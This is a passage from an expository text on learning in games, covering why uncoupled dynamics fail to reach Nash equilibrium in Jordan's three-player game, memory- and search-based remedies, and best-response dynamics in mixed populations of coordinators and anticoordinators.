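If Ben goes to the Harbour with probability y, Ana is indifferent when a₁(1 − y) = y. The same calculation for the other two gives the only equilibrium:

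$$x = \frac{a_3}{1+a_3}, \qquad y = \frac{a_1}{1+a_1}, \qquad z = \frac{a_2}{1+a_2}$$

Each friend's equilibrium probability depends only on the payoffs of the person who avoids them. If Cleo's payoff at the Harbour rises from 1 to 1.083, Ana's equilibrium probability of choosing the Harbour rises from 0.5 to 0.52, while Ben's and Cleo's stay at 0.5. Ana can't detect this change from her own payoffs.

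### Why the equilibrium repels

Suppose an uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game of this family. Play that starts at an equilibrium must stay there, so in the game with a₃ = 1.083 nobody moves at (0.52, ½, ½). Ana's payoffs in that game are the same as in Jordan's game. Her motion depends only on her own payoffs and the current strategies, so she does not move at (0.52, ½, ½) in Jordan's game either. The same argument works for any x near ½, with a₃ = x/(1 − x). So when Ben and Cleo are at ½, Ana stays at any x near ½, although her equilibrium strategy in Jordan's game is ½. Varying a₁ gives the same result for Ben, and varying a₂ gives it for Cleo.

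Let J, the Jacobian matrix, hold the partial derivatives of the three friends' motions at the equilibrium of Jordan's game. Its diagonal entries measure how each friend's motion responds to that friend's own error, and all three are zero by the argument above. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. Their real parts are the rates at which small errors grow. If every small error died out exponentially, all the real parts would be negative and could not sum to zero, so the equilibrium cannot attract play in this way. Unless all the real parts are zero, which Hart and Mas-Colell rule out by assumption, at least one is positive and some errors grow.

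The same trick fixes more of the matrix. If Ana's payoff stays at 1 while Ben's and Cleo's both vary, the equilibrium can be any point (x, ½, z) near the centre, so Ana does not respond to Cleo's errors either. She can respond only to Ben's, Ben only to Cleo's and Cleo only to Ana's:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d \\ e & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda^3 = cde$$

The three cube roots of any nonzero number lie at equal angles on a circle around zero, so at least one of them has a positive real part. For the replicator dynamic, c, d and e are all −½, and the eigenvalues are −½ and ¼ ± 0.43i. As before, an error that all three friends share dies out, while errors that rotate among them grow. If Ana moved towards Ben instead of away from him, c would be +½ and the eigenvalues would be ½ and −¼ ± 0.43i. A different pattern of errors, one that grows, would then replace the shared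 one.

So every rule of this kind fails either in Jordan's game or in one of its neighbours, however close to 1 we require the three payoffs to be. Hart and Mas-Colell also give an example in which two players each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each player's best response is the point twice as far out as the other player's, and play again moves away from the equilibrium at the centre.

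### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers rules that are smooth, deterministic and dependent only on the current strategies, and convergence here means that small errors die out exponentially. The theorem does not formally cover the continuous best-response dynamic, because players change direction abruptly at the point of indifference, but that rule also fails to converge in Jordan's game.

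Uncoupled rules can still reach equilibrium in families of games where a player can infer something about the others' payoffs from their own. In a zero-sum game, for example, Ana's payoffs determine Ben's, and optimistic rules converge.

They can also reach correlated equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell had published such a rule, regret matching, in 2000. Suppose Ana has just gone to the Terrace. She works out how much more she would have earned on average if she had gone to the Harbour every time she chose the Terrace, and she switches with a probability proportional to that amount. If everybody does this, the joint frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. In one correlated equilibrium of Jordan's game, a mediator picks each of the six profiles of the cycle with equal probability and tells each friend where to go. A friend sent to the Harbour knows that the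 person they avoid is at the Terrace with probability ⅔, so obeying is their best choice. Each friend expects ⅔ instead of the ½ of the Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which the learning process must involve coordination if the equilibrium concept does not.

The theorem also distinguishes being at an equilibrium from reaching one. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that if rational players know their own payoffs and what the others are playing, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Uncoupled rules use the same information. It lets each friend check their own part of an equilibrium, but in Jordan's game it does not lead all three to one.

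### Remembering two rounds

Players could try actions at random until they reached an equilibrium, and then stop, if they could recognise one alone, but each player knows only whether she herself is satisfied.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, examined this idea in discrete rounds, where players see everybody's actions and may randomise. They first showed that when each player reacts only to the last round, no rule almost surely leads play to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Their example adds a third café, the Garden, to Jordan's game. If all three friends meet there, each earns 6, more than they can earn in any other way, and this is the only pure equilibrium. But a friend who goes there alone earns 1, and if exactly two go, all three earn nothing.

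The proof again uses games that Ana cannot tell apart. Suppose she is satisfied at the current profile. We can change Ben's and Cleo's payoffs so that this profile becomes the only pure equilibrium, and in that game a successful rule must keep her where she is. Her own payoffs are the same in both games, so she must also stay put in the original. Now start at (H, T, T), where only Ben is dissatisfied, so only he may move. If he tries the Garden, Ana and Cleo are still satisfied and stay where they are. At most one friend is ever at the Garden, so the three never meet there.

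Remembering one more round is enough to remove the obstacle. Hart and Mas-Colell's rule has two parts:

- If everybody did the same thing in the last two rounds, and your action is a best response, repeat it.
- Otherwise, choose an action at random, with equal probabilities.

Once the players have played the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all repeat it forever. From any other state, there is some chance that they get there within three rounds, because somebody may move and the players may then happen to play the same equilibrium twice. The repetition is a public signal for each player to check her own payoffs. A satisfied player now has to stay put only after a repeated round, so the proof for one round of memory fails.

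The rule is slow in large games. If N profiles are equally likely and only one is an equilibrium, players take about N² rounds on average to play it twice in a row. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so they would need about a million rounds.

In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) worked out exactly when players need the second round of memory. With two players, one round is enough if best responses are always unique or if one player has only two actions. With three players, one round is enough if best responses are unique and one player has only two actions. All larger games require two rounds. They also showed that players with enough memory don't need randomness, by giving two deterministic rules. One uses three rounds of memory and works in every game with a pure equilibrium. The other uses two rounds and works if every player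 has at least four actions.

Jordan's game itself has no pure equilibrium. For such games, Hart and Mas-Colell extend the rule to repeated blocks of K rounds. If the last 2K rounds consist of the same block twice, and a player's frequencies in the block are nearly a best response to the others' frequencies, she keeps repeating her part of the block. Otherwise she randomises. Each player's long-run frequencies then almost surely converge to an approximate equilibrium, if K is large enough for the precision required.

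This guarantee still allows the miscoordination trap. In Jordan's game, the block (H, H, H), (T, T, T) passes the test. If the friends repeat it over and over, each spends half the time at each café, which matches the equilibrium exactly, but they are always all together and earn nothing. Hart and Mas-Colell show that remembering a finite number of past rounds is not enough to make the round-by-round probabilities converge almost surely to approximate equilibrium in all games. Players can achieve this if they also have a finite memory for things other than recent actions, such as which phase of a search they are in.

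Memory makes a similar difference when strategies are quantum states. In *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) proved that memoryless uncoupled rules fail in a family of just four games. They also proved that a few bits of memory are enough for any finite family of this type, but that no finite memory is enough for the whole continuum of such games.

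### Searching with nothing but one's own payoffs

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe a rule that requires even less information, for a player who never observes her opponent and may not know that she has one. She keeps a hat full of tickets, each naming an action, and draws from it every period, so the hat represents a mixed strategy. Now and then the telephone rings, and during the call she absent-mindedly picks an action at random. At the end of each "day", which consists of many periods, she compares her average payoff from the hat with the average that each action earned during calls. If some action did better by more than a fixed tolerance, she replaces her hat with a randomly chosen one. Otherwise she keeps it for another day.

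Suppose Ana and Ben play matching pennies and each hat holds four tickets, so the probability of going to the Harbour is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. There are 25 pairs of hats. If the days are long enough for accurate averages and the tolerance is 0.1, both friends are satisfied only when each hat has two tickets for each café. If Ana has that hat but Ben's sends him to the Harbour with probability ¾, she discovers during her calls that going to the Harbour gives her an average payoff of ½, while using her hat gives her 0, so she picks a new hat. The search continues until both happen to hold the right hats.

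Foster and Young prove that in any finite two-player game, with suitably chosen tolerances, hats and days, play is within ε of equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. The players occasionally leave the equilibrium when an unlucky day produces misleading averages, so the proof has to show that they take much less time to find an equilibrium than to leave one. Random replacement of hats gets players out of the cycles in which fictitious play gets stuck, and their reluctance to change keeps their strategies fixed long enough for them to learn something. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that strategies converge almost surely to a Nash equilibrium in finite games with any number of players.

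Players search for pure equilibria less blindly under Young's "interactive trial and error learning" (2009). A content player usually repeats her action, but occasionally experiments and keeps a new action if it pays more. If her payoff falls though she has not changed anything, she waits to see whether the fall lasts. If it does, she becomes discontent and tries actions at random until she accepts one, and she is more likely to accept an action that pays well. In games with generic payoffs and at least one pure equilibrium, players who follow this rule spend most of their time at a pure equilibrium. They are not guaranteed to stay there, and Babichenko (2012) proved in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* that no rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs leads almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one.

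All these rules rely on search, which is slow. In 2010, Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour put a lower limit on how long it takes by counting the bits that players have to exchange. With n players and two actions each, a player's payoff table has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a billion for 30 players, but a round reveals only n bits, one for each player's action. They proved that under any uncoupled procedure, reaching a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n. The communication needed to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially. The exponential limit is a more practical objection to Nash equilibrium than the 2003 theorem, because neither memory nor randomness overcomes it.

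### Looking ahead

Players can also get round the theorem without any searching, by keeping track of how their payoffs are changing. In 2005 Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan added such a term, known to engineers as derivative action, to fictitious play and gradient play. Near the equilibrium of Jordan's game, plain gradient play moves the friends' errors u (Ana's), v (Ben's) and w (Cleo's) according to

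$$\dot{u} = -v, \qquad \dot{v} = -w, \qquad \dot{w} = -u$$

and errors that rotate among the friends grow at rate ½. Now let each friend respond to where their payoffs will be γ units of time from now if the current trend continues. Ana's equation becomes u̇ = −(v + γv̇), and the others change in the same way. An eigenvalue μ of the old system turns into

$$\lambda = \frac{\mu}{1 - \gamma\mu}$$

The rotating errors have μ = ½ ± 0.87i, which gives λ = −½ ± 0.87i when γ = 1. These errors now shrink at rate ½ instead of growing at that rate.

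Each friend still uses only their own payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled. The theorem does not cover it because each friend needs an extra variable to estimate the trend, a running record of recent payoffs. The Jacobian matrix gains a row and a column for each of these variables. The record fades as new payoffs replace old ones, which adds negative entries to the diagonal and makes the trace nonzero. Optimism, which stabilises matching pennies, is the same idea in discrete steps.

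Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study gradient play with any number of extra variables. They prove that for every isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, some rule of this type makes play that starts nearby converge to it. The same rule also works in all sufficiently similar games. In Jordan's game, only one player needs to look ahead while the other two use plain gradient play. In their simulations, that rule still reached the equilibrium with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added to the payoffs.

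But no single linear rule of this type works for all games. Toonsi and Shamma prove this by multiplying one player's payoffs in Jordan's game by a constant m, which changes neither the best responses nor the equilibrium. For the rule above, with γ = 1 and accurate estimates of the trend, one can calculate that the equilibrium attracts nearby play only if m lies between ⅛ and 8. If Ana's payoffs are much smaller than the others', errors rotate so slowly that looking one unit ahead does not correct them enough. If her payoffs are much larger, she overreacts to every change in the trend. A player could avoid this problem by rescaling her own payoffs to a standard size, which a fixed linear rule does not do. Toonsi and Shamma's result therefore shows more about rules with fixed coefficients than about looking ahead in general.

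Their positive result covers only play that starts near the equilibrium, and it does not show how players would find suitable coefficients without knowing the whole game. Reaching a mixed equilibrium is also not always desirable. Toonsi and Shamma prove that gradient play can settle at the mixed equilibrium of a two-player coordination game only if the rule is itself unstable. A player who used such a rule might never settle on the better action, even if payoffs were constant.

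### Most large games with a pure equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell's examples are worst cases. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) ask how typical they are among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. They draw the best-response graph, which keeps only the preference-graph arrows that lead to a player's best response. They call a game connected if every profile that is not a pure equilibrium has a path of arrows to every pure equilibrium.

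If the number of players n is large compared with the number of actions, the share of games that are not connected shrinks exponentially in n. In a connected game, players almost surely end up at a pure equilibrium if they follow a simple rule called best response with inertia. In every round, each player switches to her best response with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats her last action, so every path of single moves has some chance of occurring. The rule uses only the last round of play. By the 2006 theorem, it must fail in some games, but these are a tiny minority.

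Traps like the one at (H, T, T) are rare in large random games because they require several neighboring profiles at each of which only one player wants to move. With 20 players and two actions each, a random profile leaves each player satisfied with probability ½, so the chance that exactly one is dissatisfied is about 1 in 52,000. Potential games are also rare, because a single cycle anywhere in the graph rules out a potential, and a large random game almost certainly contains a cycle.

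Johnston and colleagues' theorem does not apply to games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37% of large random games because the number of pure equilibria roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. If the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the share of connected games stays below 1. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes, and Hart and Mansour's result suggests that it can take very long. The games that people play are also not random. Jordan's ring has only three players, and each cares about only one other, a structure that random payoffs almost never produce in large games.

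### A loop of equilibria

The theorem of 2003 leaves the possibility that players who know everybody's payoffs could always converge. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some games even this is impossible for rules that are continuous, deterministic and memoryless. They use a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

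| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of this game's nine profiles are pure equilibria: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action. That player gets the same payoff from both actions, and every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six sides.

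The space of all mixed strategies has no hole, but a loop does. If all play ended up on the loop and could linger nowhere else, the rule would continuously shrink the whole space onto a ring around a hole. That is impossible for much the same reason that a rubber disc can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing. Milionis and colleagues make this precise with the Conley index, an algebraic measure of the holes around a set that a dynamic keeps in place. A set that attracts everything must have the same index as the whole space, and the loop's index is different. Some starting points therefore never lead to the loop.

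They rule out a condition stricter than convergence of play. They call a point chain recurrent if play starting there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way, and the condition requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the equilibria. A rule fails this condition if each path settles down but small disturbances could carry play round a cycle.

Milionis and colleagues prove that their theorem still holds for approximate equilibria, with approximations of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It holds for a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on ties. But this version rules out less than it seems to, because it requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the set of approximate equilibria. In a slightly perturbed version of the game, which has no ties, there is a rule that takes all players to an exact equilibrium.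 It violates the condition only because not all the other approximate equilibria are chain recurrent.

### A computational barrier instead

Biggar and colleagues make two objections to the topological theorem. Its game is degenerate, with numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and it rules out a very demanding kind of convergence. The impossibility disappears if either feature is removed. In a game without such coincidences, one can pick an equilibrium in advance and move all players straight towards it. Milionis and colleagues had already described a rule of this kind, in which the speed is proportional to the total gap, so play that starts at any other equilibrium stays there.

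The rule is of little use to learners, because somebody has to find the equilibrium first. Finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for these hardest problems, and most researchers believe that none exists. Biggar and colleagues therefore propose that the real obstacle is computational. They conjecture that if some rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, and players can always compute its next step in polynomial time, then every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. The conjecture covers rules that take any number of steps and use everybody's payoffs.

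Biggar and colleagues prove this for the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium. Anyone who could quickly compute the direction of motion at a single point could quickly find an equilibrium, because the direction gives a line on which one lies, and they give a fast method for finding every equilibrium on a given line. They also construct a subtler rule that divides the strategy space into parallel slices, each with its own equilibrium that attracts the play inside it, and blends the directions near the borders. If the game has only one equilibrium, there is one slice and every direction points to that equilibrium, but if it has several, the direction at a random point almost surely misses them all. A fast way to compute the direction would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard.

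A more general result covers learning rules with a quantity that falls at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If such a rule and its quantity were both easy to compute, PPAD would equal CLS, a subclass that most researchers think is strictly smaller.

Without such a quantity the conjecture is open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it. Such a proof would query a hypothetical convergent rule for its next step at a moderate number of points and use the answers to compute an equilibrium. But an adversary could answer every query with a tiny step of a well-known dynamic that is easy to compute and does not always converge. The prover could have computed these answers alone, and the adversary could still extend them to a convergent rule. A proof would have to use the fact that the rule is easy to compute everywhere, including at points that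 were not queried.

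## Crowds and networks that mix coordinators and anticoordinators

In a crowd, a person usually reacts to how many others choose an action, not to who they are. In fashion, the standard example, some people like to wear what most of their friends wear and others like to stand out. In 2008 the economist Matthew Jackson proposed a model in which every linked pair plays a game. Two coordinators play the both-match game, two anticoordinators play the both-mismatch game, and a mixed pair plays matching pennies.

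As in networks with only one kind of player, coordinators prefer the Harbour when the share of their friends there is above their threshold, and anticoordinators prefer it when the share is below theirs.

### One mixed link

Suppose Ana, a coordinator, and Ben, an anticoordinator, share a link somewhere in a large network, and everybody else stays put. Their other friends' choices and their own tastes then enter Ana's payoff as a fixed number a and Ben's as a fixed number b. With 1 for the Harbour and −1 for the Terrace, her payoff is $x_A(x_B + a)$ and his is $-x_B(x_A + b)$. If the two of them go once round the loop of matching pennies, their gains are:

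| Move | Mover's gain |
|---|---|
| Ben leaves the Harbour: (H, H) → (H, T) | 2 + 2b |
| Ana follows: (H, T) → (T, T) | 2 − 2a |
| Ben returns: (T, T) → (T, H) | 2 − 2b |
| Ana returns: (T, H) → (H, H) | 2 + 2a |

The gains add up to 8 whatever a and b are. In the strict kind of potential game, the potential function rises by exactly what each mover gains, so going around the loop would raise it by 8. But the loop ends at the profile where it started, so the function's value can't have changed. A single mixed link therefore rules out such a function in a network of any size.

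A weaker potential, which only has to rise when somebody gains, may still exist. If two coordinator friends stay with Ana at the Harbour, a is 2 and she would lose 2 by following Ben, so the loop breaks. Cao, Qin and colleagues prove in *Dynamic matching pennies on networks* (2019) that when people stand in a line or a ring, all with thresholds of ½, a weaker potential exists unless every link joins a coordinator to an anticoordinator. When it exists, people who take turns always settle.

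The trouble comes from attaching the wish to match or differ to people instead of links. Suppose Ana and Ben want to match each other, while Ben and Cleo want to differ. Call the first link friendly and the second hostile. The sum of $x_i x_j$ over the friendly links, minus the same sum over the hostile ones, is then a potential. Vanelli (2023), in *On mixed network coordination/anticoordination games*, points out that this works for any mixture of friendly and hostile links, as long as both people on each link feel the same way about it. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Coordination Games*, take up the harder case of one-way links, where Ana may feel differently about Ben than he does about her.

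### When everyone observes everyone

Without a potential function, a mixed group may have no pure equilibrium. Vanelli and colleagues give an exact condition on the thresholds for one to exist when everyone observes everyone else.

The condition is simplest in a very large crowd with smoothly spread thresholds. Let α be the fraction of coordinators, $F(z)$ the share of coordinators with thresholds up to z, and $G(z)$ the share of anticoordinators with thresholds above z. If a share z of the crowd is at the Harbour, the share who want to be there is

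$$W(z) = \alpha F(z) + (1-\alpha)\, G(z)$$

An equilibrium is a share z with W(z) = z. Since W is continuous and stays between 0 and 1, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, so an equilibrium always exists.

In a finite group W moves in jumps and can skip over the diagonal. Suppose m of n people are at the Harbour. Someone there sees a share (m − 1)/(n − 1) of the others at the Harbour, and someone at the Terrace sees m/(n − 1). A coordinator whose threshold lies strictly between these two shares is unhappy at either café. An anticoordinator whose threshold lies between them, or equals one of them, is happy at either. Everybody else is happy at only one café. An equilibrium with m people at the Harbour therefore exists exactly if no coordinator's threshold lies strictly between the two shares and everyone can be placed at a café where they are happy, with m people in total at the Harbour.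 Only n + 1 values of m need checking.

Take Ana and Cleo as coordinators and Ben and Dan as anticoordinators, all with thresholds of ½.

| m | Share seen from H, from T | Coordinators at H | Anticoordinators at H | Total at H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | –, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, ⅓ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | ⅓, ⅔ | unhappy at either | 0 to 2 | – |
| 3 | ⅔, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, – | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No total matches its m, so this group has no pure equilibrium. If Dan's threshold rises to 0.8, an equilibrium exists at m = 3. Dan then sees a share of ⅔ if he is at the Harbour and 1 if he is at the Terrace, so he is happy at either café and the total can be 3, which matches m. In this equilibrium, Ana, Cleo and Dan stay at the Harbour and Ben stays at the Terrace.

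If all thresholds are ½, whether a group has an equilibrium depends only on how many coordinators and anticoordinators it has. When coordinators outnumber anticoordinators by at least two, there are two equilibria, in which all the coordinators are at one café and all the anticoordinators at the other. Otherwise, groups of even size have no equilibrium, and groups of odd size have equilibria only because people stay put when tied. In those equilibria, everyone at the fuller café sees the others split exactly in half.

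### Cohesive groups

On a network, people react only to their friends, so the numbers of each kind no longer determine whether play settles. Suppose thresholds are ½ and every coordinator has at least as many coordinator friends as anticoordinator friends. If all the coordinators are at the Harbour, none of them gains by leaving, whatever the anticoordinators do. With the coordinators staying put, the game among the anticoordinators has a potential, so they settle too. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) calls such a set of coordinators cohesive and proves that cohesiveness is sufficient for a pure equilibrium to exist.

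Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, extend this to any thresholds by giving each person imaginary, stubborn friends who never change café, so that every threshold becomes ½. A coordinator with four friends and a threshold of ¼ goes to the Harbour if more than one friend is there. With two stubborn friends added at the Harbour, she goes if more than three of her six friends are there, which is the same rule. They also prove a mirror-image condition. If the anticoordinators can form two camps, one at each café, so that each has at least half of her friends in the opposite camp or among the stubborn at the other café, then the anticoordinators stay where they are and the coordinators settle around them.

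*Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) finds that when players have more than two actions, coordinators still need enough local support, and anticoordinators need enough options to avoid matching their friends.

Even if an equilibrium exists, people may never reach it. One of Vanelli's examples works roughly like this. There are two groups of four coordinators, and everyone in a group is friends with the other three. Ana, a ninth coordinator, has one friend in each group and a third friend, Ben, an anticoordinator who knows nobody else. It is an equilibrium for all nine coordinators to be at the Harbour and Ben at the Terrace. But suppose one group starts at the Harbour and the other at the Terrace. Nobody in either group ever moves, because each has three friends at her own café. Ana's two coordinator friends are at different cafés, so she follows Ben while he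 tries to avoid her, and the two of them play matching pennies forever.

To exclude this, Vanelli adds a condition called indecomposability. Whenever there are coordinators at both cafés, at least one of them must want to switch, even if all her anticoordinator friends are at her café. If the coordinators are cohesive and indecomposable, some sequence of best responses leads from any starting profile to an equilibrium with all the coordinators at one café. People who update one at a time in random order therefore reach such an equilibrium in finite time.

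The placement of mixed links can matter as much as their number. Suppose four coordinators stand at the corners of a square, with links along its sides and across one diagonal, and have a total of four links to anticoordinators. If one end of the diagonal has two of these links, the other end has none and the remaining corners have one each, both conditions hold. If every corner has one, the coordinators are still cohesive, but when they split into two pairs of neighbours, neither pair is certain to break up, so the guarantee is lost.

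These conditions are sufficient, but large networks often don't meet them. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang prove that if coordinators, anticoordinators and stubborn people of both kinds are scattered at random over a large sparse random network, there is almost surely no pure equilibrium. Their proof needs only one small group, in which an anticoordinator has three friends, one a coordinator with no other friends and the other two stubborn people at different cafés. The two stubborn friends cancel out, so the anticoordinator and the coordinator are left playing matching pennies. Such a group almost certainly occurs somewhere in a large enough random network. One pair that never settles is enough to rule out an equilibrium, though, so nearly everyone else may have settled. In general, deciding whether a mixed network has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard.

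### When everyone updates at once

If all players best-respond at the same time in every round, play is deterministic and must eventually repeat. Groups made up only of coordinators or only of anticoordinators end up either settling or alternating between two states, while one coordinator and one anticoordinator playing matching pennies repeat every four rounds. Cao, Qin and colleagues worked out what happens on larger networks when every threshold is ½ and tied players keep their current action.

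Suppose first that every link is mixed. Writing i for the coordinator and j for the anticoordinator on each link, consider the sum

$$Q_t = \sum_{\text{links } ij} \left(x_i^{t+1} x_j^t - x_j^{t+1} x_i^t\right)$$

The sum $Q_t$ measures how well everybody's next choice suits their friends' current choices. Each person makes her own part of the sum as large as she can. If everyone's next choice were instead the opposite of her choice two rounds earlier, the sum would equal $Q_{t-1}$, so Q never falls. Since Q has only finitely many possible values, it must eventually stop rising. From then on, nobody does strictly better than she would by reversing her choice from two rounds earlier. Someone with an odd number of friends never faces a tie, so she must make that reversal, and her choices run H, H, T, T and repeat.

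People with an even number of friends can face ties. The network still has a cycle of four rounds if no two of these people are linked, but the cycle can last 12 rounds if any are. In a network with only one mixed link, it can last six.

The shape of the network also matters:

| Network | Possible cycle lengths | Large network with types drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1, 2 or 4 | Almost always settles |
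| Ring, kinds not strictly alternating | 1, 2 or 4 | Almost always settles |
| Ring, kinds strictly alternating | Sometimes as long as the ring or twice as long | Almost never occurs |
| Star (one centre, all others linked only to it) | 1, 2 or 4 | Length 4 about half the time, if both kinds are equally likely |

On a line or a ring, each person has at most two friends, so one friend whose choice suits them is enough to satisfy them. Once two neighbouring coordinators are at the same café, neither ever moves again. Their other neighbours can then move at most once more before they also stop, and the same happens to the next people along the line. If both kinds are present, three people of the same kind in a row are enough to make this happen from any start, and a long random line almost certainly contains such a trio.

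A ring that strictly alternates coordinators and anticoordinators has no such refuge. Simulations found cycles of 8 rounds in a ring of eight and 12 rounds in a ring of six. Like Jordan's one-way ring, an alternating ring has no pure equilibrium if the number of anticoordinators is odd. But if a coin toss decides each person's type, a ring of 20 people strictly alternates only once in about 524,000 cases.

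In a star network, everyone but the centre watches only the centre. If most of them are the opposite kind from the centre, the centre and the majority play matching pennies, and play enters a cycle of length 4 from every start. If most are the same kind as the centre, play settles when the centre starts out satisfied. If the centre starts out dissatisfied, it and its friends keep swapping cafés, like the mismatched friends in the both-match game. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (2012) simulated general networks and found that best-response updating usually gives people good outcomes, and that moving at the same time mostly makes outcomes worse.

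### Forty-two people who never settle

Updating one at a time does not always make a mixed crowd settle down, even if everyone observes everyone. Ramazi and Roohi (2022), in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators*, study a population of 42 people who update one at a time and choose between A and B. In one of their examples, A means volunteering. Some people volunteer only if enough others have, and some feel obliged to volunteer only if few others have. Each person's threshold is a number of other volunteers.

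| Kind | Chooses A if the number of others choosing A is | People | Behaviour in the first cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoordinators | at most 18 | 4 | Always A |
| | at most 9 | 3 | Wander |
| | at most 8 | 1 | Wander |
| | at most 7 | 3 | Wander |
| Coordinators | at least 5 | 3 | Always A |
| | at least 10 | 2 | Wander |
| | at least 14 | 10 | Always B |
| | at least 19 | 1 | Always B |
| | at least 25 | 15 | Always B |

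Seven people always choose A, so the number of A-players never falls below 7. A wandering anticoordinator switches to A only if there are at most 9 A-players, so the wandering anticoordinators can never push the total above 10. When the total is 10, the two wandering coordinators may also switch to A, which raises it to 12, but nobody else wants to. The total therefore stays between 7 and 12, and in that range the 33 people in the fixed groups have no reason to change.

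Suppose there are 8 A-players, the fixed seven and one anticoordinator with a limit of 9. The other two anticoordinators with that limit join, which brings the total to 10, and then both coordinators join, which brings it to 12. Two of the three anticoordinators find A too crowded and leave, so the total returns to 10. Each coordinator now sees fewer than 10 others, so both leave, and the total is back to 8. In the run that Ramazi and Roohi tabulate, the last wandering anticoordinator choosing A has a limit of 8 and also leaves, so the total drops to 7.

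The total cannot settle in this range. With 11 or more A-players, every wandering anticoordinator would choose B, leaving at most 9 A-players. With 9 or fewer, all three anticoordinators with a limit of 9 would choose A, bringing the total to at least 10. With exactly 10, a wandering coordinator choosing B wants to switch to A, and one choosing A wants to switch to B.

The same population can behave in two other ways. If the four most tolerant anticoordinators and the 15 most easily persuaded coordinators start by choosing A, the population cycles through four states with 18 to 20 A-players. One anticoordinator with a limit of 18 and the one coordinator who needs 19 others play matching pennies, while everyone else keeps the same choice. If all 31 coordinators choose A and all 11 anticoordinators choose B, nobody wants to change. A population can therefore have an equilibrium and still fluctuate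 forever from other starting points.

Ramazi and Roohi's theorem describes a family of positively invariant sets, which are sets of states that play never leaves once inside, whatever the order of moves. In each set, the most tolerant anticoordinators and the most easily persuaded coordinators always choose A, those at the opposite ends always choose B, and those in the middle may switch. One finds such a set by guessing who always chooses A. Adding anticoordinators to the A-players, least tolerant first, and then coordinators gives the largest possible number of A-players, and removing people in a similar way gives the smallest. If the people assumed to be fixed would keep their choices at both extremes, the set is invariant. A set with a single state is an equilibrium. Both cycles above and the equilibrium belong to the family. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so it does not list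 every way a mixed population can fluctuate.

### Why larger crowds settle

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023), in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, asked whether these fluctuations persist in large populations. They started with 30 people: 12 anticoordinators with a threshold of 0.885, and 18 coordinators with thresholds of 0.89 (three people), 0.604 (three), 0.481 (three), 0.444 (one) and 0.21 (eight). They then repeatedly doubled the population up to 3,840, with the same proportions and thresholds, and ran each size 100 times with random starts and orders of moves. The highest and lowest shares of A-players drew closer together as the population grew, and eventually merged.

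In the group of 30, the anticoordinators choose A if at most 26 others do, and the three most demanding coordinators choose A if at least 27 others do. No number of A-players leaves both groups satisfied, and the number can swing between 24 and 30. In a group of 240, the two limits are 212 and 214. With 213 A-players, some anticoordinators choose A and some choose B, none of them wants to switch, and the demanding coordinators keep choosing B. The outcomes differ because the gap of 0.005 between the two thresholds is less than one person in the small group and more than one in the large group.

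Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that this happens in general. As the population size goes to infinity, the size of the fluctuations, measured as a share of the population, almost surely goes to zero. The large crowd follows a smooth equation. People get the chance to revise at random and everyone reacts to the same total share x of A-players, so

$$\dot{x} = W(x) - x$$

where W is again the share of people who want to choose A. A point that moves along a line under such an equation cannot go round in circles, because to come back it would have to pass the same place in the opposite direction. It must head for an equilibrium. At a stable equilibrium, either each group with a common threshold is unanimous, or one group of anticoordinators is split and holds the share exactly at its threshold. A split group of coordinators is unstable, because one more A-player makes the rest want to follow.

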